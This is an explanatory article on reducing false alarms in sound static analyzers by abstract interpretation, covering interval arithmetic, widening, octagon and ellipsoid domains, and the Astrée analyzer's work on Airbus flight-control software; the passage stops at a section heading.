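# Cutting false alarms in sound static analyzers without giving up soundness

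## What a sound analyzer promises and why it raises false alarms

A static analyzer is a program that examines another program without running it and reports how it can behave. Many analyzers look for run-time errors, which are operations that go wrong while a program executes, such as a division by zero, a read beyond the end of an array, or an arithmetic result too large for the machine to store. A *sound* analyzer reports every error of the kind it checks for, so if it reports none, that proves no execution contains one. Testing can't prove this, because it covers only the runs somebody thought to try. The drawback of soundness is the *false alarm*, a warning about an error that no real execution can produce. The guarantee is of little use to engineers who have to examine thousands of false alarms, so much of the work of building these tools is removing the alarms while keeping the guarantee.

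Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, explains the problem with three sets. Let P be the states the program can really reach, S the safe states, and A the states that the analyzer's model of the program allows. S comes from the specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do. The analysis is sound if A always contains P. When A fits inside S, so does P, and the program is safe. When A extends outside S, the analyzer raises an alarm, but the error may not be real. It is real if P also extends outside S, and the alarm is false if P lies wholly inside S. Precision is how closely A fits P.

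For run-time errors, nobody has to write S by hand. Every division requires a nonzero divisor, and every array access requires an index in range. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues point out in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (a 2003 conference paper, put online again in 2007) that a tool can extract these conditions from the source code.

### Running a program on intervals

A concrete state gives every variable one value. To cover all executions, an analyzer would need the set of all states that can occur at each point of the program, and such sets are usually far too large to list. Abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977, replaces each set with a short description that covers every state in it. A family of such descriptions is called an abstract domain. One of the simplest is the interval domain, which keeps only a lower and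 an upper bound for each variable. The *concretization function* γ maps a description to the set it stands for, so γ([a, b]) is the set of all x with a ≤ x ≤ b.

Each instruction then exists in two versions. The real one, F, takes a set of states to a set of states. The abstract one, F♯, takes a description to a description. For every description a, the two must satisfy

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F♯(a)).

The condition holds when running the real instruction on every state that a covers produces only states that the abstract result covers. If two abstract instructions each satisfy the condition, so does one followed by the other, so a designer can prove an analyzer sound one instruction at a time.

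The soundness condition allows F♯ to cover too much but never too little, so an F♯ that always returns "any value" satisfies it. Many sound choices lie between that useless result and the tightest one the domain can express. Moving from a looser choice to a tighter one in this range can remove false alarms without losing soundness.

Take an integer x between −2 and 2 and the expression 1/(x\*x + 1). It is safe, since a square is never negative. The interval rules for sums and products are

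[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

and the product rule treats its two operands as unrelated. For x\*x it has to allow for −2 times 2, which no execution ever computes, and so it gives [−4, 4]. Adding 1 gives [−3, 5]. Zero lies in that interval, and the analyzer raises a false alarm.

An additional rule for a variable multiplied by itself removes the alarm. If [a, b] contains 0, the rule puts the square in [0, max(a², b²)]. The product x\*x then gets [0, 4] and the divisor gets [1, 5], which excludes 0. The new rule still satisfies the soundness condition, because the square of any number between a and b is at least 0 and at most the larger of a² and b².

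Deleting the warning would have produced the same clean report for this program. But suppose somebody changes the expression to 1/(x\*x − 1), which fails at x = 1 and x = −1. With the square rule, the analyzer computes the interval [−1, 3] for the divisor, which contains zero, so it correctly raises the alarm again. A filter that drops division warnings about squares would hide this error, so a clean report would no longer prove that the program is free of division by zero.

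Blanchet and colleagues found the same weakness in real control software. For the assignment X := X − 0.2·X with X in [0, 1], plain interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 1], while the true range is [0, 0.8]. Their analyzer (an early version of Astrée) first rewrites the expression as 0.8·X. The two forms are equal for real numbers but not always for floating-point numbers, so the analyzer adds an error term for rounding. It uses the rewritten form only where the plain interval calculation has already ruled out overflow and other arithmetic errors. The square rule also requires ruling out overflow, because 46,341 times itself comes out negative on a machine whose 32-bit integers wrap around. With x in [−2, 2], the square cannot overflow.

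Soundness therefore always depends on a stated account of what programs do when they run. *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes three such accounts. The first is the C standard, which leaves many points open, such as the exact size of an integer. The second adds the choices of a particular compiler and machine, which settle those points. The third adds what the user knows, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. An analyzer that is sound for every conforming compiler would have to assume the worst on each open point, and Blanchet and colleagues expected this to cause unacceptably many false alarms. They built their analyzer for a known compiler and machine, with sensor ranges supplied by the user. Assumptions like these remove alarms legitimately as long as they are true.

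### Branches and loops

Intervals also lose information where two paths meet. After an if-statement, the analyzer merges the intervals from the two branches into the smallest interval that covers both, so [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂] become [min(l₁, l₂), max(u₁, u₂)]. If one branch sets d to −1 and the other sets it to 1, the merged interval is [−1, 1]. A later division by d then raises an alarm because the interval contains 0, although d is never 0. More precise arithmetic would not remove this alarm, because an interval that contains −1 and 1 cannot exclude 0. The analyzer needs a richer domain, or it has to keep the two branches separate for longer (partitioning), and both take more time and memory.

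Miné gives a related case in which x starts in [−10, 10] and the program divides x by its absolute value only after checking that x isn't 0. An interval can't leave out a point in its middle, so it still contains 0 after the check, and the analyzer reports a false division-by-zero alarm. Miné clears the alarm by running the analysis backward from the supposed error. The divisor could be 0 only if x were 0 just after the check, which is impossible because the check excludes 0.

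Loops are harder. Consider a program that sets x to 0 and adds 1 as long as x < 40. At the head of the loop the analyzer needs a loop invariant, a description that covers the state on every arrival there. The exact set of values is the smallest X that satisfies

X = {0} ∪ {x + 1 : x ∈ X and x < 40}.

Such an X is a fixpoint: another pass through the loop adds no values. Plain repetition with intervals produces [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on up to [0, 40], and would never finish for a counter with no limit. Widening forces the repetition to end by comparing two successive intervals and replacing any bound that is still changing with infinity. Here [0, 0] has grown to [0, 1], so widening gives [0, +∞]. The loop test cuts this to [0, 39], and the addition gives [1, 40], which fits inside [0, +∞], so the analyzer has found an invariant. After the loop, where x ≥ 40, the analyzer is left with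 [40, +∞].

This result is sound but too coarse. The real value of x is exactly 40, but the analyzer would now raise a false alarm on an access to element x of a 41-element array. A second phase, narrowing, analyzes the loop again from the stable result and replaces infinite bounds with the finite ones it computes. This gives [0, 40] at the loop head and exactly 40 after the loop. In Miné's version of the example, the widening phase takes eight iterations, and would even if the limit were a million.

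An analyzer must keep widening until the interval is stable, because the intermediate intervals may leave out real states. Narrowing starts from a result that is already correct, so the analyzer can stop narrowing at any time.

Narrowing doesn't always recover the precision that widening loses. If x counts down from 40 and the loop stops at x = 0, widening gives [−∞, 40], and one more pass through the loop reproduces the infinite bound. A widening that tries 0 before −∞ finds [0, 40]. Widening can also give a less precise result from a more precise input. In Miné's example, a loop adds 2 to V while V ≤ 50. Without narrowing, the analysis ends with [51, +∞] if V is exactly 1 on entry, but with [51, 52] if V is only known to be in [1, 52]. So making one part of an analysis more precise won't necessarily reduce the number of alarms.

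### The limit on all analyzers

Refinement cannot remove the false alarms on all programs. Suppose a tool always finished, caught every division by zero and never falsely reported one. Take any program Q that contains no division, and append a division by zero after its last instruction. The new program is safe exactly when Q runs forever. The tool could therefore decide whether any such Q halts, and Turing proved that no program can do this. Rice extended the result in 1953 to every nontrivial property of what programs compute. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) extend it to analyzers in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*. They show that an analyzer can always terminate, be sound and always find the strongest true statement in its domain only if the domain is trivial, meaning that each of its statements holds for every program or for none.

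So every automatic, terminating, sound analyzer for run-time errors raises a false alarm on some correct program. The theorem does not determine which program, so an analyzer could still raise no false alarms on all the software that a given company has written.

Cousot (2000), in *Partial Completeness of Abstract Fixpoint Checking*, worked out when the check succeeds. Leaving termination aside, an analyzer proves a correct program correct exactly when its domain can express a description A with three properties:

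- γ(A) contains all the starting states.
- No step of the program leads out of γ(A).
- γ(A) contains only safe states.

For any single correct program, somebody can design a domain containing such an A, and Blanchet and colleagues note that full precision is possible for any finite class of programs. But Cousot also proved that finding the right A is essentially the same task as proving the program correct. Designing a domain is worth the effort if it then works for many programs.

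### Counting the imprecision

The number of alarms, the obvious measure of precision, depends on which operations a program contains. *Analyzing the Analyzers* (Zheng and Yao, June 2026) counts states instead. It expresses the real behavior of a piece of program as one logical formula over fixed-size integers and the abstraction of that behavior as another. A model counter, a tool that counts the solutions of a formula, then finds how many states satisfy the abstraction but not the real behavior. The false-positive rate is the share of the abstraction's states that are spurious in this way, and precision is 1 minus that rate.

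One of their examples has two positive integers x and y with x·y ≤ 6. Fourteen pairs satisfy this. The best interval description lets both variables run from 1 to 6, which gives 36 pairs, 22 of them spurious, for a precision of 39%. Another example is x\*x with x in [−2, 2], where the only real values are 0, 1 and 4. The product rule covers nine values, for a precision of 33%, and the square rule covers five, for 60%. The square rule still includes two spurious values, but neither is −1, so it raises no alarm about 1/(x\*x + 1). An analyzer can therefore be quite imprecise and still raise no false alarm, as long as none of the spurious values would cause an error.

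Zheng and Yao took 2,006 formulas that two existing analysis tools had generated from standard C verification benchmarks. For each formula, they computed the best description that each of four domains can give.

| Domain | What it can express | Mean precision | Mean time per formula, counting included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | bounds on single variables | 76.1% | 5.6 s |
| Zone | the same, and bounds on differences x − y | 76.6% | 36.6 s |
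| Octagon | the same, and bounds on sums x + y | 77.2% | 68.0 s |
| KnownBit | which bits of a variable must be 0 or 1 | 85.7% | 7.0 s |

Tracking relations between variables improved precision by barely one percentage point over plain intervals and took twelve times the computation. Relational domains may still be useful, because a relation that excludes very few states may exclude the one state that triggers an alarm. The figures also leave out losses from widening, since they describe the best abstraction of a single formula, and Zheng and Yao had to drop 1,094 of their 3,100 formulas to keep the counting feasible.

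### General-purpose analyzers around 2000

By the turn of the century, sound analyzers were being used on industrial software. *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges*, by Cousot, reported that analyzers could handle 220,000 lines of C without help from the user. One analyzer had examined the Ada code of the Ariane 5 rocket, which included 60,000 lines of flight software and 30,000 lines for the inertial measurement unit, and had automatically found the error that caused flight 501 to fail. Polyspace Technologies, a French company founded in 1999, was developing commercial analyzers for Ada and C.

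These tools aimed to accept any program in their language, and they left many cases undecided. Cousot put the share at 5 to 10%, and Blanchet and colleagues, in the 2002 paper, put it at 5 to 20%. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the project's web page at École Normale Supérieure, reports that general-purpose tools typically raise false alarms on 10 to 20% of a C program's basic operations.

Whether that is tolerable depends on the use. A compiler that removes array checks can tolerate it easily, because it drops the checks it can prove superfluous and leaves the others in the running program. For flight-control software, checking for errors at run time may not be acceptable, so a person has to resolve every alarm beforehand. Even a 1% rate means 1,000 false alarms in a program with 100,000 operations, as École Normale Supérieure points out.

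Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5% rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof. They don't break the estimate down, but it is plausible. Five percent of 100,000 operations is 5,000 alarms, which would take about three working years at only an hour each. Proving the whole program by hand seemed likely to take far longer, since their 2002 paper cites a reported 600 person-years for 80,000 lines of C.

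Undecidability rules out a tool that is automatic, sound and free of false alarms for every program. Blanchet and colleagues therefore argue in their 2002 paper that zero false alarms is attainable only by restricting both the properties and the programs. They chose to check for the absence of run-time errors in a single family of control software, whose programs are similar enough in structure for one specialized analyzer to handle them all.

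## Building an analyzer for one family of programs: Astrée, 2001–2003

In 2001 Airbus was planning a large new airliner. Software would control more of the bigger aircraft, so the program would be much larger and expensive to test. Mauborgne, one of the eight original developers, traces the project to this plan in his course slides, *ASTRÉE*. École Normale Supérieure dates its start to November 2001. The developers' first analyzer, described in their 2002 paper, could handle programs of a few thousand lines. Their 2003 paper describes how they went on to analyze a program of 132,000 lines.

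### The code

The programs control aircraft. Control engineers draw block diagrams of filters, limiters and switches, and a proprietary tool generates most of the C code from them. Every program in the family sets up its state variables and then loops forever, reading the sensors, computing the outputs and the new state, writing the outputs, and waiting for the next clock tick. The largest one in the 2003 study had 75,000 lines after preprocessing and about 10,000 global and static variables, or over 21,000 if each array element is counted separately.

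In some ways this code is easy to analyze. It allocates no memory while running, it uses pointers only to pass arguments to functions, and no function calls itself. The analyzer can therefore list all the memory cells in advance. It can also analyze a function separately for each call, using the values that hold there.

In other ways the code is unusually hard to analyze. Almost all of it sits inside one huge loop, and each iteration depends on state from earlier iterations. In their conference talk, Blanchet and colleagues said that 80% of the code implements nonlinear control with feedback. They also found that they couldn't leave any variable out of the analysis without losing too much precision. Where a person would write one test with an "and", the generated code stores the result of the first test in a Boolean variable, does something else, runs the second test, and only then retrieves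 the first result.

The team couldn't ask for code that was easier to analyze, because industrial constraints ruled out any change to the way Airbus produced it. They also couldn't look at the diagrams, because the rules separate design from verification. The users gave them the ranges of a few hardware inputs and a maximum running time.

### Tracing alarms to their causes

Blanchet and colleagues began with a program from the family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, and assumed that every alarm the analyzer raised on it was false. Ten years of service don't prove this, but the assumption only guided the search for causes. Each repair to the analyzer still had to satisfy the soundness condition, so a real error would have continued to raise an alarm.

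In each round, the designers picked a few sample alarms and traced each one backward through the program to the point where the analyzer had lost the information it needed. If an existing domain could express the missing fact but the rule for some instruction was looser than necessary, they tightened the rule. If a widening had overshot, they changed how the analyzer iterates over loops. If no existing domain could express the fact, they designed a new one. Information lost at one point stays lost in all the code that follows, so a single repair typically removed dozens of alarms, if not hundreds.

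Reading backward through the program was laborious, so the team built a slicer, a tool that extracts the part of a program that a given point depends on. But everything in the code depended on everything else, and the slices were far too large. The team made more progress by following only the variables about which the analyzer had very little information.

The 2002 analyzer raised 1,200 false alarms on the big program. The 2003 paper mentions over 100,000 operations that might fail, so the rate was already around 1%, well below the 5 to 20% of general-purpose tools. Two ideas from the earlier work, one for counters and one for widening, had contributed to this low rate.

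### Counters, thresholds and delays

Control programs count events. A typical counter R goes up by 1 on every tick while some input is on, and returns to 0 when the input goes off. Interval analysis finds no upper limit for R, so the analyzer warns of an overflow. Blanchet and colleagues traced many false alarms to counters like this.

In reality R can't grow faster than the clock, and the system has a maximum continuous operating time. The designers added a hidden variable, *clock*, which counts ticks. For each variable x, the analyzer keeps intervals for x − clock and x + clock as well as for x. In the example, R − clock never exceeds 1. If the operating time allows at most N ticks, R is at most N + 1, and the alarm disappears if N + 1 fits in a machine integer.

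The second idea is *widening with thresholds*. Plain widening immediately replaces a growing bound with infinity. This version instead uses a finite set T of thresholds, which includes −∞ and +∞. It moves a growing upper bound to the smallest threshold that covers it, and a falling lower bound to the largest threshold below it.

Suppose the loop computes X := 0.9·X + 35, starting from 0, and the thresholds are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The actual values of X rise toward 350. The analyzer tries 100 as the upper bound and gets 0.9·100 + 35 = 125, which exceeds 100. It then tries 1,000 and gets 935, which is within the bound, so [0, 1000] is an invariant. If it had gone straight to infinity, narrowing could not have brought the bound back down, because 0.9 times infinity is still infinite.

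The same argument covers every assignment X := αX + β with 0 ≤ α < 1. If M is at least |β|/(1 − α) and at least the magnitude of the starting value, then αM + |β| ≤ M, and [−M, M] is stable. So T only has to contain one such M, and nobody needs to calculate the smallest. Blanchet and colleagues spaced their thresholds geometrically. The spacing hardly mattered at first, but after they had removed many other causes of imprecision, they had to set the thresholds closer together to eliminate some of the remaining alarms.

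Thresholds can still fail when two variables depend on each other. For example, suppose each round sets the next X to the last Y plus 1, and the next Y to 0.9 times the last X. The true limits are 10 for X and 9 for Y. Suppose widening has brought both bounds to 10. The next X can reach 11, so widening raises its bound to 100. Y can then reach 90, so its bound also rises to 100. X can then reach 101, so its bound rises to 1,000, and both bounds keep rising this way to infinity.

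*Delayed widening* avoids this. The analyzer merges without widening for the first few rounds, and later skips widening whenever a variable that had been growing has just settled. With both bounds at 10, Y has just settled, so X grows only to 11. The next bound computed for Y is 9.9, which is below its current bound of 10, so the loop is stable. A fairness rule keeps the analyzer from putting off widening forever.

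Blanchet and colleagues also made the analyzer treat the first iterations of a loop separately from the later ones, so that it doesn't mix start-up values with the values of normal operation.

### Octagons in small packs

For many loops, the analyzer can find no finite bound unless it tracks a relation between variables. *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, a 2005 overview by Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, gives the example of a rate limiter, which keeps an output from changing too fast. Its input X lies in [−128, 128], the permitted step D lies in [0, 16], and S is the last output. The program computes R = X − S. If R ≥ D, the new output is S + D. If R ≤ −D, it is S − D. Otherwise, it is X.

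With intervals alone, an output in [−M, M] leads to a next output in [−M − 16, M + 16], so the bound grows by 16 every round and never settles. Intervals miss the fact that R + S equals X and so never exceeds 128. In the branch with R ≥ D, R is at least 0, so S is at most 128 and S + D is at most 144. The other branch is symmetric, so [−M, M] is stable for any M ≥ 144. With its thresholds, Astrée settled on [−261, 261]. This is loose, since the real output never leaves [−128, 128], but it is far from an overflow.

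The *octagon domain*, which Miné had developed, can represent relations of this kind. It stores constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c and computes each c during the analysis. Zheng and Yao found that, averaged over many formulas, octagons exclude few states that intervals don't. In the rate limiter, though, the analyzer needs one such constraint to find any bound on the output.

Octagons need less time and memory than general linear inequalities, whose requirements can grow exponentially, but their memory still grows with the square of the number of variables and their time with the cube, which is about nine trillion for 21,000 variables. Blanchet and colleagues therefore split the variables into small *packs* with one octagon each. Before the analysis starts, the analyzer scans the source code and makes a pack for each block between curly braces, using the variables that occur there in linear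 assignments and tests. On the 75,000 preprocessed lines, this produced 2,600 octagons with four variables on average. Larger packs took more computation and didn't improve precision on this family.

Only 400 of the 2,600 octagon packs helped. The analyzer lists them, so a team can do a full run overnight and use only the helpful packs the next day. This is safe even if somebody has since changed the program, because leaving out an octagon can only make the description looser.

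*Varieties of Static Analyzers* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) isolates the effect of octagons in a small test. X starts at 10, Y starts at 100, and a loop lowers both by 1 as long as X ≥ 0. Astrée warns that Y may fall below the smallest machine integer when octagons are switched off. Switching them on removes the warning, because Astrée then uses the fact that Y − X stays at 90.

### Booleans and separate paths

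Storing test results in Boolean variables also causes false alarms. In the lines B := (X = 0) and, later, "if not B, Y := 1/X", the division is safe because B is false only when X isn't 0. An analyzer that describes X and B separately loses that connection before it reaches the division, so it warns of a possible division by zero.

The designers used a *decision tree*, which branches on the values of Boolean variables and keeps a separate set of intervals at the end of each branch. If X is an unsigned integer, the tree records X = 0 where B is true and X ≥ 1 where B is false. The programs contain about 4,000 Booleans, and each one can double the size of the tree, so a single tree was infeasible. The designers again grouped variables into packs. At first they linked Booleans only through simple copying, which gave packs of at most four Booleans and removed dozens of alarms. Following more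 complicated Boolean expressions removed more, but some packs then grew to 36 Booleans, and the analyzer became very slow. The team then capped the number of Booleans per pack and found that three, which makes at most eight branches, was precise enough.

*Trace partitioning* addresses a similar loss of precision that involves no Boolean. In the earlier example, a false alarm arises because the divisor is −1 on one branch and 1 on the other, and an octagon can't exclude the 0 between them either. The analyzer therefore postpones the merge and analyzes the code after the test twice, once for each branch.

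Postponing every merge would create too many cases, since ten tests in a row already give 1,024. Astrée postpones merges only in functions that the user selects, and merges the cases when the function returns. In this family, the functions that needed this were those that step through two arrays together, where a[i] and b[i] satisfy a numerical constraint that a[i] and b[j] generally don't. Blanchet and colleagues found postponing merges simpler than designing a domain for such constraints.

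### Rounding

Rewriting X − 0.2·X as 0.8·X, as described earlier, is one case of a general method. Astrée turns each arithmetic expression into a sum of variables with intervals as coefficients, plus a constant interval. For Z := X − 0.25·X, the coefficient of X becomes a very narrow interval around 0.75, and the constant interval is about 10⁻³⁸ in size; both allow for rounding. A related domain records which expression a variable stands for. The generated code sometimes copies X into Z and then computes X − Z, and this domain lets the analyzer replace the difference with 0.

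The allowance for rounding is essential because floating-point arithmetic does not follow the rules of ordinary algebra. By those rules (x + 1) − (x − 1) is 2, but Cousot and colleagues show a C program that computes it for x = 1,125,899,973,951,488 and prints 134,217,728. At that size, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 134,217,728 apart and x lies exactly halfway between two of them, so x + 1 rounds up and x − 1 rounds down. An analyzer that used exact arithmetic would conclude that the answer is 2 and could miss a real error later in the program.

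Octagons rely on laws that hold only for real numbers, such as that adding two inequalities gives a third. So Astrée first replaces each floating-point operation with the same operation on real numbers plus a worst-case rounding error, then passes the result to domains that work on real numbers. This assumes that the processor rounds as the IEEE 754 standard prescribes and that the compiler doesn't fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds differently.

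The analyzer also rounds in its own calculations, always outward to stay sound. A loop may therefore map an interval exactly onto itself, but the computed result is slightly wider, so the stability check fails. The remedy was to make each candidate interval slightly larger than necessary. If the loop pulls values inward, as multiplying by 0.9 does, the extra width leaves room for the rounding error. The final stability check is still the ordinary sound one, so a badly chosen margin makes the analysis slower and less precise but can't make the analyzer accept a false invariant.

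### The digital filter

After all these additions, the analysis still had no information whatever about some floating-point variables. Blanchet and colleagues looked at the code that computed them and found *second-order digital filters*, which smooth a signal by combining each new input with the last two outputs. Filters are everywhere in control software. In simplified form, with X as the last output, Y as the one before and t as the contribution of the input, each round computes

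X′ = aX − bY + t, Y′ = X.

Take a = 1.5, b = 0.7 and |t| ≤ 1. If X and Y both lie in [−M, M], interval arithmetic gives

|X′| ≤ 1.5M + 0.7M + 1 = 2.2M + 1,

which is larger than M whatever M is. Every threshold fails, and the analyzer ends with no bound. Yet the real filter is stable. The calculation allows X = M and Y = −M at every round, and the filter can't keep producing that combination. Octagons fail as well. As Cousot and colleagues explain in the 2005 overview, each round rotates the region of possible (X, Y) pairs and shrinks it a little, so some corner of a box or an octagon always sticks out.

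An ellipse has no corners. For the right one, define

Q(X, Y) = X² − aXY + bY².

For these coefficients, Q = (X − 0.75Y)² + 0.1375Y². This is positive except at the origin, so the pairs with Q(X, Y) ≤ k fill an ellipse. Positivity requires a² < 4b, which holds here because 2.25 < 2.8.

Now run one round without any input, so that (X, Y) becomes (aX − bY, X):

Q(aX − bY, X) = (aX − bY)² − a(aX − bY)X + bX²

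= a²X² − 2abXY + b²Y² − a²X² + abXY + bX²

= b(X² − aXY + bY²) = b·Q(X, Y).

The round multiplies Q by exactly b, or 0.7. Since Q is a positive quadratic form, √Q measures length in a stretched version of the plane, and it obeys the triangle inequality. One round without input multiplies this length by √b, about 0.837. The input then moves the point by (t, 0), whose length is √Q(t, 0) = |t|. Together,

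√Q(X′, Y′) ≤ √b·√Q(X, Y) + |t|.

If the old pair satisfies Q ≤ k and |t| ≤ 1, the new length is at most √b·√k + 1. The new pair is therefore still inside the ellipse as long as √b·√k + 1 ≤ √k, that is,

√k ≥ 1/(1 − √b) ≈ 6.12.

So k ≈ 37.5 gives an invariant, provided that the starting pair lies inside the ellipse, as (0, 0) does.

To turn this into a bound on X, fix X and choose the Y that makes Q smallest, which is Y = aX/(2b). The minimum is X²(4b − a²)/(4b). It can't exceed k, and therefore

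|X| ≤ 2√(bk/(4b − a²)) ≈ 2 × 1.128 × 6.12 ≈ 13.8.

The bound of 13.8 isn't tight. Adding up the sizes of the filter's responses to a single unit input shows that, if the filter starts from zero, the worst possible sequence of inputs takes |X| to about 9.3. But a floating-point number overflows at around 10³⁸, so 13.8 is easily small enough to rule out overflow.

Cousot and colleagues point out that giving the analyzer the correct bounds by hand doesn't work. Given |X| ≤ 9.3 and |Y| ≤ 9.3, the interval domain computes a bound of about 21.5 for the next round of the loop, so it can't confirm the bounds it was given. The analyzer has to be able to express an invariant that one round of the loop preserves, and no interval is preserved for this filter.

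The actual *ellipsoid domain* also allows for rounding in the program by replacing √b with a slightly larger factor. In the example, the factor increases by about 10.5 times the relative rounding error, which is around one ten-millionth for 32-bit numbers, so the bound barely changes.

The domain relies on intervals for the bound on t and returns a bound on X to them after each filter step. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues describe the whole tool in *Combination of Abstractions in the ASTRÉE Static Analyzer* as a network of domains that cooperate in this way, which lets designers add more domains.

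The exchange matters when the program resets a filter, as real code sometimes does. Suppose a reset can put X and Y anywhere in [−10, 10]. From these intervals alone, the analyzer can only conclude that Q ≤ 320, and the bound on X rises to about 40. If the analyzer also uses the fact that the reset makes X and Y equal, Q becomes (1 − a + b)X², which is at most 20. The reset values then lie inside the ellipse found above, so the bound on X stays at 13.8.

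The designers found the shape by hand from typical examples. The domain could then fill in a and b for any filter with 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, including filters in code that nobody had inspected.

### From 1,200 alarms to none

The refinements cut the 1,200 false alarms to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes and 550 MB of memory on a 2.4 GHz PC. Reusing the list of helpful octagon packs reduced this to 40 minutes and 150 MB. In the talk, Blanchet and colleagues add that a commercial analyzer had failed on this software, taking prohibitively long and raising a very large number of false alarms.

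Such running times depended on data structures as much as on domains. After every test, the analyzer merges two descriptions of all the variables. Longer programs have more tests and more variables, so a naive design takes time proportional to the square of the program's length. Because a branch usually changes only a few variables, the team stored the descriptions in balanced trees that share their unchanged parts, and a merge skips those parts. This made the analyzer seven times faster on a 10,000-line program.

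For most of the additions, the 2003 paper gives no separate alarm count, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. Filters are the exception. In 2004 Feret, in *Static Analysis of Digital Filters*, ran the analyzer on the same 132,000-line program at three levels of filter support. Without any filter domain it gave 639 warnings, and with the ellipsoids it gave 10. (He counted warnings separately for different calls of a function, so the 10 needn't match the 11 of the year before.)

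A more accurate domain brought the number down to 6. The ellipsoid treats each round's input as an unrelated disturbance, but in a real filter the contributions of successive inputs largely cancel. Feret's domain calculates the effect of the recent inputs exactly and uses the ellipse only for what remains and for rounding errors. For one filter with inputs in [−10, 10], the ellipse formula alone bounds the output at about 272, while Cousot and colleagues report that Astrée finds a bound of 13.4.

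Feret (2005) repeated the comparison on three programs of the family. This table from the paper shows the number of false alarms, with analysis time in brackets.

| Lines of C | No filter domain | Ellipsoids only | With input history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 574 (1 h 02 min) | 3 (53 min) | 0 (47 min) |
| 216,000 | 207 (8 h 23 min) | 0 (6 h 25 min) | 0 (4 h 08 min) |
| 379,000 | 790 (11 h 34 min) | 0 (30 h 26 min) | 0 (10 h 14 min) |

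The most precise setting was also the fastest on all three programs. Filter domains made each round of the loop analysis slower on all three, but the analysis needed far fewer rounds to converge. The table is also the best evidence for designing an analyzer for one family of programs, since the filter domains cleared hundreds of alarms on each program.

Astrée had its first complete success in November 2003. According to École Normale Supérieure, it proved fully automatically that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors. The program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes and 300 MB of memory on a 2.8 GHz PC.

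It is less clear how the last few alarms were eliminated. Feret's 2004 paper still lists 6 on a program of this size, and mentions that changing three lines of code would eliminate them without altering the program's behavior. École Normale Supérieure's account of the A340 result mentions no such change. The proof would be equally valid either way, but it would be slightly weaker evidence of what the analyzer can do if someone had first changed the program to suit it.

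### Full precision for any finite class

Blanchet and colleagues justify the project with the result that full precision is possible for any finite class of programs. Cousot proved the theorems behind this result, but they fall far short of guaranteeing that this kind of work will succeed.

Cousot shows that a domain with two descriptions is enough to analyze a single program without false alarms. One description, G, stands for all the states from which the program can never reach an error, and the other stands for all states. If the program is correct, G has the three properties that a successful check requires, so the analyzer can answer "safe" at once. If the program is incorrect, some starting state lies outside G, so the alarm is true. For a finite class of programs, a designer can put one such G per program into the domain.

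But finding G amounts to proving the program correct, so a domain built this way would be a list of finished proofs, and the analyzer would only look up the right one. The analysis would be very efficient because people would have done all the work beforehand, but it would be useless for the next version of the software unless the list already included a proof for that version.

The theorem shows that a suitable analyzer is possible in principle for any finite class of programs, but the designer must still do all the work of finding it. Blanchet and colleagues describe their actual target as infinite but specific classes of programs, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

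The invariant that Astrée found for the main loop of the big program fills a text file of over 4.5 MB. It includes 9,600 interval constraints, 25,400 clock constraints, about 38,000 octagonal constraints and 1,900 ellipsoids. It also contains over 16,000 floating-point constants, at most 550 of which appear in the program's text. Somebody would have had to supply all of this for a list of finished proofs, and revise it after every change. With Astrée, people supplied a handful of general shapes, and the analyzer worked out the constants for each program. This was possible because the tool that generates the C code uses the same few constructions over and over.

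Astrée's abstract domains may not fit programs outside the family. Cousot and colleagues give a small program that divides by an integer x only if 7y² − 1 = x² for some integer y. No such integers exist, because a square leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, while 7y² − 1 leaves 6. The division therefore never runs, but Astrée still raises an alarm. A designer could add a domain for remainders of squares, but they note that it is easy to produce infinitely many other programs that defeat the analyzer. Nobody writes flight software like that, so the gap does no harm in practice.

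Ordinary control code can also fall outside the family. In *A Generic Ellipsoid Abstract Domain for Linear Time Invariant Systems* (2012), Roux, Jobredeaux and colleagues observed that Feret's filter domain covers only a specific class of controllers, and proposed a more general ellipsoid domain for linear systems. Specialists were still designing new domains for software closely related to the original family nearly ten years after the A340 proof.

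## Airbus engineers bring the alarms to zero, and where the method strains

Astrée's designers cleared the alarms on the A340 software themselves. Airbus wanted its own engineers to be able to do this for other programs, because a first run usually leaves some false alarms even on programs within the family. In *Astrée: from Research to Industry* (2007), Delmas and Souyris describe how they did this on an Airbus control program with about 200,000 preprocessed lines and over 10,000 global variables. Each full run took about six hours.

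Before the first run, the engineers had to supply what was missing from the C source. They recoded some assembly functions in C and removed others. They gave a range for every hardware input and limited the main loop to 3,600,000 clock ticks, which is ten hours if a tick lasts 10 milliseconds. They replaced the library's sine function with one that returns any value between −1 and 1. The first run produced 467 alarms.

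### Tracing an alarm with a small program

An alarm message gives the exact operation, the chain of function calls leading to it, and the range that Astrée computed for the result. Astrée can also print the interval it computed for every global variable in the main loop. Astrée's designers had only the generated C to work from, but the engineers also had the program's block diagram. They wrote the intervals on its arrows and followed the arrows backward from the alarm until a range suddenly grew for no apparent reason. It helped to start with functions that the program uses in many places, and with alarms early in the flow of data, because clearing those often cleared others.

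Testing each fix on the full program would have taken six hours, so the engineers copied the suspect code into a small program, declared its inputs with the ranges that the full run had computed, and experimented there.

An alarm can disappear on the small program without a fix, because Astrée sometimes produces a less precise result from a more precise input, and vice versa. Delmas and Souyris say this hardly ever happens. When it does, they consider the alarm probably false, but they don't treat the disappearance as proof. Every fix had to go back into the full program for another run.

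### From 467 alarms to 327

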